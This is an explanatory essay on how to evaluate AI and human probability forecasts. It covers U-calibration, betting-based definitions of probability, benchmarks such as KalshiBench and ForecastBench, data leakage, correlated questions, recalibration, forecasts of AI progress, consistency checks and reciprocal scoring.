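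### Forecasts for users nobody has met

Höltgen's account works best when the forecaster knows who will use the forecasts. Weather services and AI systems that answer questions from the public don't know this. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) ask what such a forecaster can offer all its users at once.

A user's regret here is how much more they lose by acting on the forecasts than they would have lost by acting on the base rate, the overall share of events that occurred. A good score on a single scoring rule doesn't guarantee low regret for every user. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days, and a forecaster says 2% on half the days and 98% on the other half. It rains on 5 of the 2% days and 45 of the 98% days. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.096, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

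A shopkeeper with a flood barrier wastes $5 by putting it up on a dry day and loses $95 by leaving it down on a rainy one, so the threshold for putting it up is a 5% chance of rain. A shopkeeper who follows the forecasts puts up the barrier only on the 98% days, wastes $25 on the five dry ones, and suffers $475 of damage on the five rainy days with a 2% forecast, for a total cost of $500. A shopkeeper who knew only the base rate would put up the barrier every day and lose $250. Following the forecasts is also worse than using the base rate for everyone else whose threshold lies between the 2% forecast and the 10% frequency of rain on those days, or between 90% and 98%. Users with thresholds between 10% and 90% do better with the forecasts.

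The **U-calibration error** is the largest regret under any proper score with values between −1 and 1. If it grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, every user's average regret shrinks to zero or below. An evaluator doesn't have to try all of the infinitely many such scores, because scores for single thresholds, which Kleinberg and colleagues call V-shaped, are enough to find the largest regret to within a factor of two. An evaluator could repeat the shopkeeper's calculation for thresholds from 1% to 99% and report the worst result.

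Good calibration guarantees a low U-calibration error, but the reverse isn't true. The first section described a forecaster that says 49.9% when an event never happens and 50.1% when it always does. Its expected calibration error is 0.499, but no user would do better by relying on the base rate of 50% instead. Almost all users would make the same choices with either, and the few whose thresholds lie between the two forecasts would make perfect choices by following the forecaster.

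U-calibration is also easier than calibration to achieve against an adversary. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomized method whose total U-calibration error after *T* forecasts grows like √*T*. The best guarantee they could cite for total calibration error was *T*^(2/3), and no method can make that error grow only like √*T*. For a million forecasts, ignoring constants, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000.

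The weakness of U-calibration error is its benchmark, the base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate has an error of zero, so a low error shows only that users lost little by relying on the forecasts instead of the base rate. To find out whether users gained anything, an evaluator still has to measure how far their losses fall below those they would have had using the base rate.

### Putting money on it

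Bets are decisions too, and some people define probabilities by them. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi considers this definition after rejecting Solomonoff's predictor. If you would be equally willing to take either side of a bet on rain at odds that imply 37%, then 37% is your probability of rain. He is sympathetic to the idea that a probability is nothing more than this. He suggests that even being surprised is like losing a bet, because you spent your time preparing for something else.

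A bet can misrepresent someone's probability if the prize is worth more in some outcomes than in others. To test whether someone gives hyperinflation a probability above about 10%, we could offer a choice between $1 if it doesn't happen and $10 if it does. But $10 buys very little during hyperinflation. Suppose a woman thinks that hyperinflation has a 20% probability and would reduce the dollar to a hundredth of its value. She would be indifferent only if the prize for hyperinflation were $400, since 0.8 × $1 equals 0.2 × $400 × 0.01. Someone who inferred her probability from those odds would get 1/401, or about 0.25%.

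Matolcsi points out that the value of money also depends on how rich you expect to be and, if you want to do good with it, on how much influence it can buy. He therefore tries other prizes, such as chocolate. You might compare eating a piece if the event happens with eating one if a random number generator gives a result below 0.10. This removes the problem with hyperinflation but creates another, which he illustrates with the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

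If Sleeping Beauty bets on heads at each waking, her break-even probability for heads is 1/3. Suppose each bet wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Half the time she gains $2, and the other half she loses $1 twice, so she breaks even on average.

If the bets pay in chocolate, her probability of heads would depend on how she values a chocolate she will forget. If two of them are twice as good as one, the probability is 1/3 again. But she may think that having the same experience twice, with no memory of it, is no better than having it once. Betting on heads then gives her the experience with probability 1/2. Betting on a generator that pays out with probability *p* gives it to her with probability *p* after heads and 1 − (1 − *p*)² after tails. Setting the average of these equal to 1/2 gives *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, so her probability of heads would be about 0.382.

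Matolcsi's favorite prize for a bet is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects its value. This works for questions about rain or hyperinflation, but not for whether we live in a simulation, because we would have to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. It may also fail for the number of alien civilizations, since another happy planet might add less value to a universe that already has many. He keeps the planets for everyday questions and concludes that no definition based on bets works for every question.

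Joyce has a more basic objection to such definitions. De Finetti often wrote as if a person's degree of belief were simply the number they would state in a game with quadratic penalties. Joyce compares this to defining temperature as whatever thermometers measure. Under that definition, we couldn't ask whether thermometers measure anything interesting, or whether two of them should agree. The hyperinflation bet seems to support him. We call 0.25% misleading because we think the woman's actual probability is 20%, which the bet failed to measure. Matolcsi could answer that she would bet at 20% if the prize kept its value, and for ordinary questions that answer seems good enough.

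Bets are still a practical check on sincerity. If the man who gives Bigfoot a 50% chance of being in the next room turns down an even bet on it, we have reason to doubt that 50% is his real opinion.

### One vote on one bill

None of these accounts supplies a number that the 70% forecast for the bill should have equaled, but they allow different complaints about it.

| Account | Possible complaint before the vote | Possible complaint after the vote |
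|---|---|---|
| Matching frequencies | It is incoherent with the forecaster's other probabilities | None |
| Closeness to the truth | Other probabilities would be more accurate whatever happens | It was 30 or 70 points from the truth |
| Usefulness for decisions | The method has a bad record on the events that matter to this user | None, except as one more case in the record |
| Betting odds | The forecaster won't bet at them, or they combine with its other odds into a certain loss | None, since fair bets also lose |

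The complaints about incoherence apply only to two or more probabilities taken together, such as 70% that the bill passes and 40% that it fails. An AI system that gives 70% and 30% is coherent, however carelessly it chose those numbers. Van Fraassen says that a meteorologist who forecasts an 80% chance of rain "need not look ashamed" if the day stays dry. Höltgen writes that "a single prediction does not have much meaning on its own", and that we should justify or criticize the policy of relying on the method. But a single outcome can prove a forecast of 0% or 100% wrong on any of these accounts, as it would if the system had said 100% and the bill had failed.

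Only the accuracy view lets us fault an intermediate forecast because of a single outcome. If someone opens the door and finds no Bigfoot in the room, the man who said 50% gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, while a neighbor who said 0.1% gets a penalty of one millionth. But a woman who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads also gets 0.25 when it lands tails, and nobody would call her forecast bad. To distinguish her forecast from the man's, we have to check his method's record in other rooms.

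## Testing AI forecasters on questions that resolve

Meteorologists build up a forecasting record by doing their job, but somebody usually has to create one for an AI forecaster. This involves choosing questions, deciding what the model may know, asking it for probabilities, determining how each question resolved and computing a score. Each of these steps can change the calibration figure, even if the model stays the same.

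### Choosing the questions

Many evaluators borrow questions from sites where people already bet or forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) built KalshiBench, a benchmark of 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US betting exchange, that all closed during a 46-day period in October and November 2025. Other evaluators write new questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts, then kept the 1,499 that passed checks for quality, clarity and duplication.

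Calibration can vary by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 25 questions on each of six subjects, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts per question. These are the expected calibration errors for GPT-5.

| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Politics | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.25 |
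| Finance | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Technology | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Sports | 0.26 | 0.25 |

News excerpts improved the forecasts on some subjects and worsened them on others. In one case, a model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, a research training program, would open in March. When given excerpts about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, it changed its answer.

But 25 questions is a very small sample. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, five times each. Its expected calibration error would average about 0.15 through luck alone, and anything from 0.07 to 0.24 would be unsurprising. Only the highest figures in the table are much evidence of poor calibration, and the differences between neighboring rows mean very little.

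Brier scores also depend on how predictable a subject is. On KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower (better) score on elections, 0.172, than on sports, 0.193, but it beat the base rate only on sports. Only 21% of the election questions resolved yes, and a forecaster who said 21% every time would have scored 0.165. On sports, where 35% resolved yes, the same strategy would have scored 0.227.

An overall calibration score depends on the mix of subjects in the test questions. Evaluators could require good calibration within each subject, as multicalibration does, but they would need many more questions.

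### How many independent events?

The 1,499 questions in Bosse and colleagues' set may depend on far fewer separate events. For example, 121 of them concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Whether a ceasefire holds can settle many of these at once, and a forecaster who misjudges it will get all of those wrong.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the errors on any two questions in the same topic have a correlation of ρ. For estimating the average error, *m* such questions are worth only

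*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 121 Gaza questions are worth about five.

Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, with 29 to 337 questions in each. The next table extends the calculation to the whole set, assuming that every forecast is 30% and that errors on different topics are unrelated. The margin of error is for the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happen.

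| Correlation within a topic | Equivalent number of independent questions | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,499 | 2 points |
| 0.01 | 536 | 4 points |
| 0.05 | 150 | 7 points |
| 0.10 | 79 | 10 points |
| 0.20 | 41 | 14 points |

The true correlation is probably near the low end for this set. Its topics are broad, and when Bosse and colleagues had a model compare random pairs of questions within a topic, the model rated 70% of the pairs completely different. But even a correlation of 0.01 removes almost two-thirds of the information.

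Question sets that use the same data series repeatedly should do worse. Evaluators can limit the problem by taking at most two questions from each series, as Nel did on Kalshi. They can also resample whole topics when calculating margins of error, as the study of 100 conjectures did with related problems.

Suppose a system's 70% forecasts come true 60% of the time. An evaluator needs about 170 independent forecasts at 70% to have an 80% chance of detecting this discrepancy at the usual 5% significance level.

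### What the model may know

A model can only forecast an event if it hasn't already learned the outcome. Evaluators who use past events therefore try to choose events that happened after the model's training data ends and to limit searches to articles published before the event. These precautions often fail. Karkar and Chopra's search tool had a date limit but still returned some later articles, which they removed. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters when they rest on questions that had already resolved, because many of these studies report leaks.

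*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) found a less obvious leak. Four models forecast whether 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion, using data from a public registry. The registry lists each trial's enrollment, which for a trial that stopped early is the number of patients who had joined by then. Nobody could have known that number at the start. Median enrollment was 296 for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones.

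Fezzi then ranked the trials by actual enrollment divided by planned enrollment. In a random pair of one completed and one stopped trial, the completed one ranked higher 75.5% of the time. With planned enrollment alone, it ranked higher 45.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

The models also recognized many of the trials. Given a description of a trial's design without its title, registry number or enrollment, Claude Opus 5.5 produced the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials. Without the enrollment figure, Claude ranked 89.9% of pairs correctly. On 136 other trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025, Claude ranked 72.2% of pairs correctly. GPT-5.5 ranked 64.7% correctly on these trials, down from 84.4% on the earlier ones.

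Part of that drop may have come from harder trials. To separate this explanation from memory, Fezzi used the fact that Claude's training data ran until June 2026, later than GPT-5.5's. If memory explained Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, the lead should have been largest on trials that finished between the two cutoffs. It was 1 percentage point on those trials and 24 points on later ones that neither model could have seen. So memory doesn't seem to explain Claude's lead, although only nine of the later trials had stopped early.

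Testing on future events avoids leaked outcomes, but the evaluator still has to decide what information the model may see. The forecasting site Metaculus hides its professional forecasters' probabilities from the bots in its FutureEval tournaments. In ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, models can see a recent market price for half the questions. Good calibration in these two tests doesn't demonstrate the same ability, because much of a model's calibration in ForecastBench can come from copying those prices.

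### Asking for a number

KalshiBench shows how much can depend on the prompt's wording. Nel asked each model to answer yes or no, then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave at least 50 on all but one of the 300 questions. If these figures were probabilities of yes, GPT-5.2 expected yes almost every time and should have been right about 40% of the time, since 40% of the questions resolved yes. But its answers were right 65.3% of the time, so it must often have answered no and then given its confidence in that answer.

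GPT-5.2's published calibration error of 0.395 is calculated by treating every figure as a probability of yes. Its average confidence in its own answers was 80.1%, about 15 percentage points higher than the share it got right. That is still substantial overconfidence, but much less than 40 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest calibration error, 0.120. It gave 177 figures below 50, so it seems to have followed the instruction, which probably explains part of its lead.

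Karkar and Chopra's results show signs of the same confusion. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly, yet its Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

Some models also give unstable numbers. In Fezzi's study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the cancer trials. When Fezzi asked it the same question six times for each of 150 trials, its forecasts for about a fifth of them jumped between 0 and 100. Developers can reduce this instability by averaging several forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, adjust the result using past errors, and stay away from 0% and 100%. Such a bot's calibration is the result of the whole procedure, and the language model inside it might do much worse alone.

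### Settling the answers

Bosse and colleagues also used AI agents to decide how each question resolved. They hired an expert forecaster to check 100 of the answers by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes each. The expert found two wrong answers and two questions that the agents should have annulled.

This is a good result, but even a few wrong answers can matter for extreme forecasts. If 2% of answers were reversed at random, events with a true probability of 1% would appear to happen about 3% of the time. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would then look overconfident at the extremes and might score worse than one that never gave a probability below 3%.

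The definition of "yes" can matter more than such errors. Fezzi's main definition compares completed trials with all those that stopped, whatever the reason. By that definition, Claude Opus 5.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, much better than the 0.193 for a constant forecast based on older trials. A stricter definition includes a stopped trial only if the stated reason was that the treatment wasn't working. Of the remaining trials, 94.1% were completed, and the same Claude forecasts scored 0.089 on them, worse than the 0.057 for a constant forecast.

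Fezzi had asked about completion, so it is unfair to test the model against the stricter definition. That definition still gives investors a reason not to read a low probability of completion as a high probability that the drug will fail.

### Scoring and recalibration

By the main definition, 75.4% of the 675 trials ran to completion. All four models' average forecasts were lower, ranging from 65.8% to 71.4%. Fezzi corrected the forecasts with Platt scaling, which converts each forecast *p* to its log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), multiplies this by one constant, adds another, and converts the result back to a probability. Fezzi chose the constants using half the trials and applied them to the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

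| Model | Average forecast, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8%, 75.5% | 0.096, 0.026 | 0.101, 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4%, 75.4% | 0.064, 0.053 | 0.129, 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4%, 75.4% | 0.083, 0.039 | 0.130, 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3%, 75.4% | 0.219, 0.024 | 0.223, 0.148 |

After the correction, DeepSeek had the lowest calibration error of the four and still the worst Brier score. Two constants repaired most of its calibration, but they couldn't help it tell which trials would stop. (All these forecasts used the leaked enrollment figures, so the Brier scores flatter the models.)

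The constants also depend on the trials used to choose them. Those trials finished more often than the models predicted, so the constants raised the average forecast by about 4 to 10 points. The same correction could make the forecasts worse on a set of trials that stopped more often.

### Experts and market prices as references

Nobody knows the best achievable score on real questions, so evaluators compare AI systems with the best forecasters they can find. ForecastBench uses superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. They mentioned that Nate Silver had predicted AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and Tyler Cowen in one or two.

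Cowen's prediction has held up better. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the observed gap could easily have arisen by chance.

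FutureEval's results are similar. In summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On yes-or-no questions, where one point is a hundredth of a unit of log loss, that lead is roughly the difference between giving 70.2% and 70% to the outcome that occurred. The p-value was 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

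The tests couldn't distinguish the performance of people from that of AI systems, but this doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The averages also obscure differences between questions. In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but their average lead was only 1.25 points because many of the bots' wins were larger.

Experts are a useful reference because they have good records and face the same uncertainty as the AI systems. FutureEval makes the fairer comparison, since its human and AI teams answer the same questions at the same time. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute must estimate statistically how they would compare on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters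 normally work in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new human round for fall 2026.

Market prices cost less to collect than expert forecasts and cover many more questions. ForecastBench uses them to adjust for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the price was 70%, the forecaster said 80%, and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

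*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used this adjustment to compare 527 entries with the prices the forecasters could see. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the institute's test models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

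But a market price isn't the correct probability either. Prices from the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.077, while prices from ten days earlier scored 0.084, because traders had learned more in the meantime. Superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 resolved market questions they answered, and the market scored 0.100. If evaluators had treated the market price as correct, they would have counted the superforecasters' improvements as errors. Bets can also misstate probabilities, as with the bet on hyperinflation in the previous section.

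A forecaster's score can change after they stop forecasting if the set of questions changes. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were the same. According to Dominus, it fell because the questions used to set the scale had become harder.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts, markets and AI systems can also all be wrong together. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and people had solved only one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites an AI solution, published in September, to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow.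 In November, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

The 5% forecast alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Suppose you were 90% sure that the forecasters were calibrated, and thought that if they weren't, events they gave a 5% chance would happen 25% of the time. After learning of the solution, you should still be 64% sure that they were calibrated, since 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.25) = 0.64. The second solution adds little evidence, because the same advances in AI probably made both possible.

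People are also more likely to discuss a low forecast when the event happens. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, asked Metaculus users about a solution before July 2025. The crowd put the chance at 1%, no solution came, and the forecast attracted no criticism.

A run of errors in one direction is better evidence. Todd gives many examples, including these.

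| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
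| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Date when AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | 2026 |

If each forecast was a median, the truth was equally likely to fall on either side, so five independent misses in the same direction would have a probability of 1 in 32. But these misses are not independent, since faster progress in AI would cause all of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the five count as fewer than two independent misses under the formula used for the Gaza questions. Todd also chose the examples after seeing what happened.

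Errors in the same direction are harder to excuse when they recur year after year. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be wrong in the same direction on many questions that are open at once. But once those questions resolve, the forecaster should adjust, so the next errors should be equally likely to go either way. (This is why Dawid's coherent forecaster had to treat her temperature results as independent coin tosses.) Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

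In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting in January 2026 that AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours by the end of the year. The prediction allowed for a recent acceleration in progress. The best figure at the time was about 5 hours. By early March it was about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered the prediction much too conservative. However, the March measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours.

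Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. Some evidence supports them, because not all the errors go in the same direction. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, and Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

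Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that popular extrapolations overestimate the length of real work tasks that AI can do. At an 80% success rate, their estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Forecasters seem to underestimate AI on benchmarks and in mathematics, and they have continued to do so through several rounds of feedback. This tendency is much less clear for work inside companies and has not appeared so far for the wider economy. Someone correcting for past errors should therefore raise forecasts of AI's mathematical results without raising forecasts of job losses.

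Even within mathematics, the correction depends on the exact question. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to solve a Millennium Problem by itself and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof by a mathematician working with Claude wouldn't count. In June 2026, the median forecast was December 2035.

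## Questions that never resolve

The Metaculus question about the Millennium Problems may stay open for decades, but an agreed rule can eventually settle it. Many questions that people want to ask an AI system have no such rule, or no outcome to apply it to. A calibration test needs outcomes, agreement about what they were, and enough comparable events to form a group. If the bill becomes law, each of these questions about it lacks at least one of those three requirements.

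| Question | Kind | What the test lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Will the law still be in force in 2126? | Distant event | An outcome in time to be of use |
| Would fewer people have died on the roads without it? | Counterfactual or causal claim | An outcome, because only one history happens |
| Will it make the country fairer? | Contested term | An agreed outcome |
| Is it just? | Moral or philosophical question | An observable outcome, and comparable questions with agreed answers |

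Evaluators can sometimes replace a question that never resolves with a related one that does, but the answer may not settle the original question. A statistic on income inequality would settle whether a country became fairer only for people who accept that definition of fairness. A randomized trial can show a treatment's average effect on a group, but not what would have happened to one patient without it. Some distant events, such as human extinction, have no past cases to count, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes even proxies for such long-run outcomes as elusive.

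Causal questions are easy to confuse with conditional ones, which sometimes do resolve. "If the government mandates masks, how many people will die of COVID-19?" has an answer if the mandate happens. But *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) warns against inferring the mandate's effect from such forecasts, because governments may be most likely to act when many people are already dying.

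| | Mild wave | Severe wave |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a mandate | 20% | 80% |
| Deaths without a mandate | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 180,000 | 360,000 |

The mask mandate saves lives in both cases, 30,000 on average. But the correct conditional forecasts are 324,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 240,000 if there isn't, because a mandate usually means the wave is severe. Someone who treated the difference as the effect of masks would wrongly conclude that masks cause 84,000 deaths.

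*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a post by the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, offers causal forecasts only under four conditions: one person decides, the forecaster has the full context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. The second condition probably matters most. If the forecaster already knows everything the decider knows, the forecaster learns nothing new about the world from the decision, and the conditional and causal forecasts should agree. Even then, the evaluator sees an outcome for only one of the two choices.

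### Checking forecasts against each other

Even without outcomes, an evaluator can check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) start with a forecasting question and have a language model write logically related ones, such as its negation. They put each question to the forecaster separately, then calculate how much a trader could be guaranteed to win by betting against its answers.

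If a system gives *A* a probability of 60% and "not *A*" 50%, a trader could sell it one share in each claim at those fixed prices, with each share paying $1 if its claim is true. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whichever claim is true. Paleka and colleagues instead use a market maker whose prices move as the trader trades. Moving a claim's price from *p* to *q* earns the trader ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) dollars if it is false, where a negative amount is a loss.

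The trader does best by moving *A* to about 55% and "not *A*" to about 45%. If *A* happens, the trader loses 8.6 cents on the first trade and gains 9.6 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 11.7 cents and loses 10.6. The guaranteed profit is about 1 cent either way. For probabilities *a* and *b*, it is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a failed check. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also have a total 10 points away from 100%, but the profit is 5.7 cents.

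They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight 2024 language models, using questions that resolved soon afterwards, so they could see whether the inconsistent forecasters were also inaccurate. The table gives some of the correlations between a forecaster's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score. A positive correlation means that inconsistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. For comparison, the last row uses errors on a general knowledge exam in place of inconsistency.

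| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Same answer to a paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| *A* and "not *A*" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on the exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check predicted accuracy very well, but negation, the simplest check, failed to predict it on the news questions. The exam predicted accuracy nearly as well as the ten checks together, so much of the link between consistency and accuracy may exist because better models are better at everything. Paleka and colleagues accept this as part of the explanation. They also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the arbitrage on particular checks, which made the forecasts more consistent on those checks but not reliably more accurate.

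In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) looked for the best combination of bets against a whole set of forecasts. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, measured in standard deviations and divided into four ranges. The 14 events were every combination of those ranges that was neither impossible nor certain. In one case, the stated probabilities were 40.0% for a return between −1 and 0, 38.3% for one between 0 and 1, and 81.7% for one between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 78.3%, so a trader could buy bets on them, sell a bet on the third at those prices, and be certain of a profit.

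The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the amount staked, against GPT-OSS-120B, to 20%, against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about single days two, five and ten years ahead, for which nobody can check the forecasts' accuracy yet. For those questions, the guaranteed profit was between 0.7% and 0.8%.

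A model's coherence depends heavily on how the evaluator asks the questions. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 questions in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. Telling the model that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" greatly increased its incoherence. A model that sees all the questions together can make its numbers add up without knowing anything more about the stock, so asking each question in a separate session is a harder test.

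### A test of the axioms

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) tested whether a model's probabilities obey the laws of probability. It compared Jev, one of the decision models in ProbabilityBench, with the language model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 short texts, each of which fit exactly one of three labels. For example, a medical abstract could support a "yes" or a "no" to its research question, or be inconclusive.

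Li and colleagues asked Qwen ten questions about each text. For each of the three labels, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two did. They then asked which label applied. Coherent answers to these questions must fit together in a fixed way, so the test needs no answer key. They took Qwen's probabilities both from the weight it gave to "yes" or "no" as its next word and from a number it wrote out.

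| | Jev | Qwen, next word | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 100% for a statement and its negation | 6.4 points | 29.3 points | 12.2 points |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 114% | 71% | 103% |

Jev was the most coherent on negation, though its error was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. The two readings of Qwen erred in opposite directions, so the result depends on both the model and how the evaluator extracts a probability from it. The test used only one wording for each type of question, so some of the incoherence may be sensitivity to wording.

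The 114% total is evidence of miscalibration, even if we don't know which labels are correct. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each text, so a third of the single-label statements are true. Jev gave them an average probability of 38%, about 5 points too high. The same reasoning works for events that nobody can check yet. If a system separately gives each of three candidates a 45% chance of winning an election in 2060, and one of them must win, its forecasts are about 12 points too high on average, whoever wins.

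Coherence alone is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues point out that a system could pass every one of their checks by giving each label 1/3 and each negation 2/3, without reading the texts. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. A system could likewise be 99% sure that our law will survive until 2126, give matching answers to every related question, and have no reason for any of them. Consistency checks can expose bad forecasts, but they can't distinguish a well-informed forecaster from one whose forecasts are consistent but baseless.

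### Scoring forecasters against each other

Peer prediction replaces the missing outcome with other people's answers. In the version Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring, the organizer recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, your best guess about their answer should be your best guess about the truth.

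Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modeling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

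Even honest, hard-working teams can share an error. Suppose two teams rely on the same published model, which gives a certain kind of outbreak a 10% probability, but such outbreaks happen 40% of the time. One forecaster has worked out the true rate and expects the other team's median to be 10%.

| Her forecast | Penalty for distance from the other team | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
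| 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

If a forecaster finds a mistake that others have missed and concludes that the probability is 40%, a Brier score would reward her for saying so, while reciprocal scoring would reward her for repeating the mistake. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that the other team will probably find whatever she found. If each of 50 members independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. A team of 50 copies of one AI system wouldn't provide the same protection, because the copies would tend to miss the same things.

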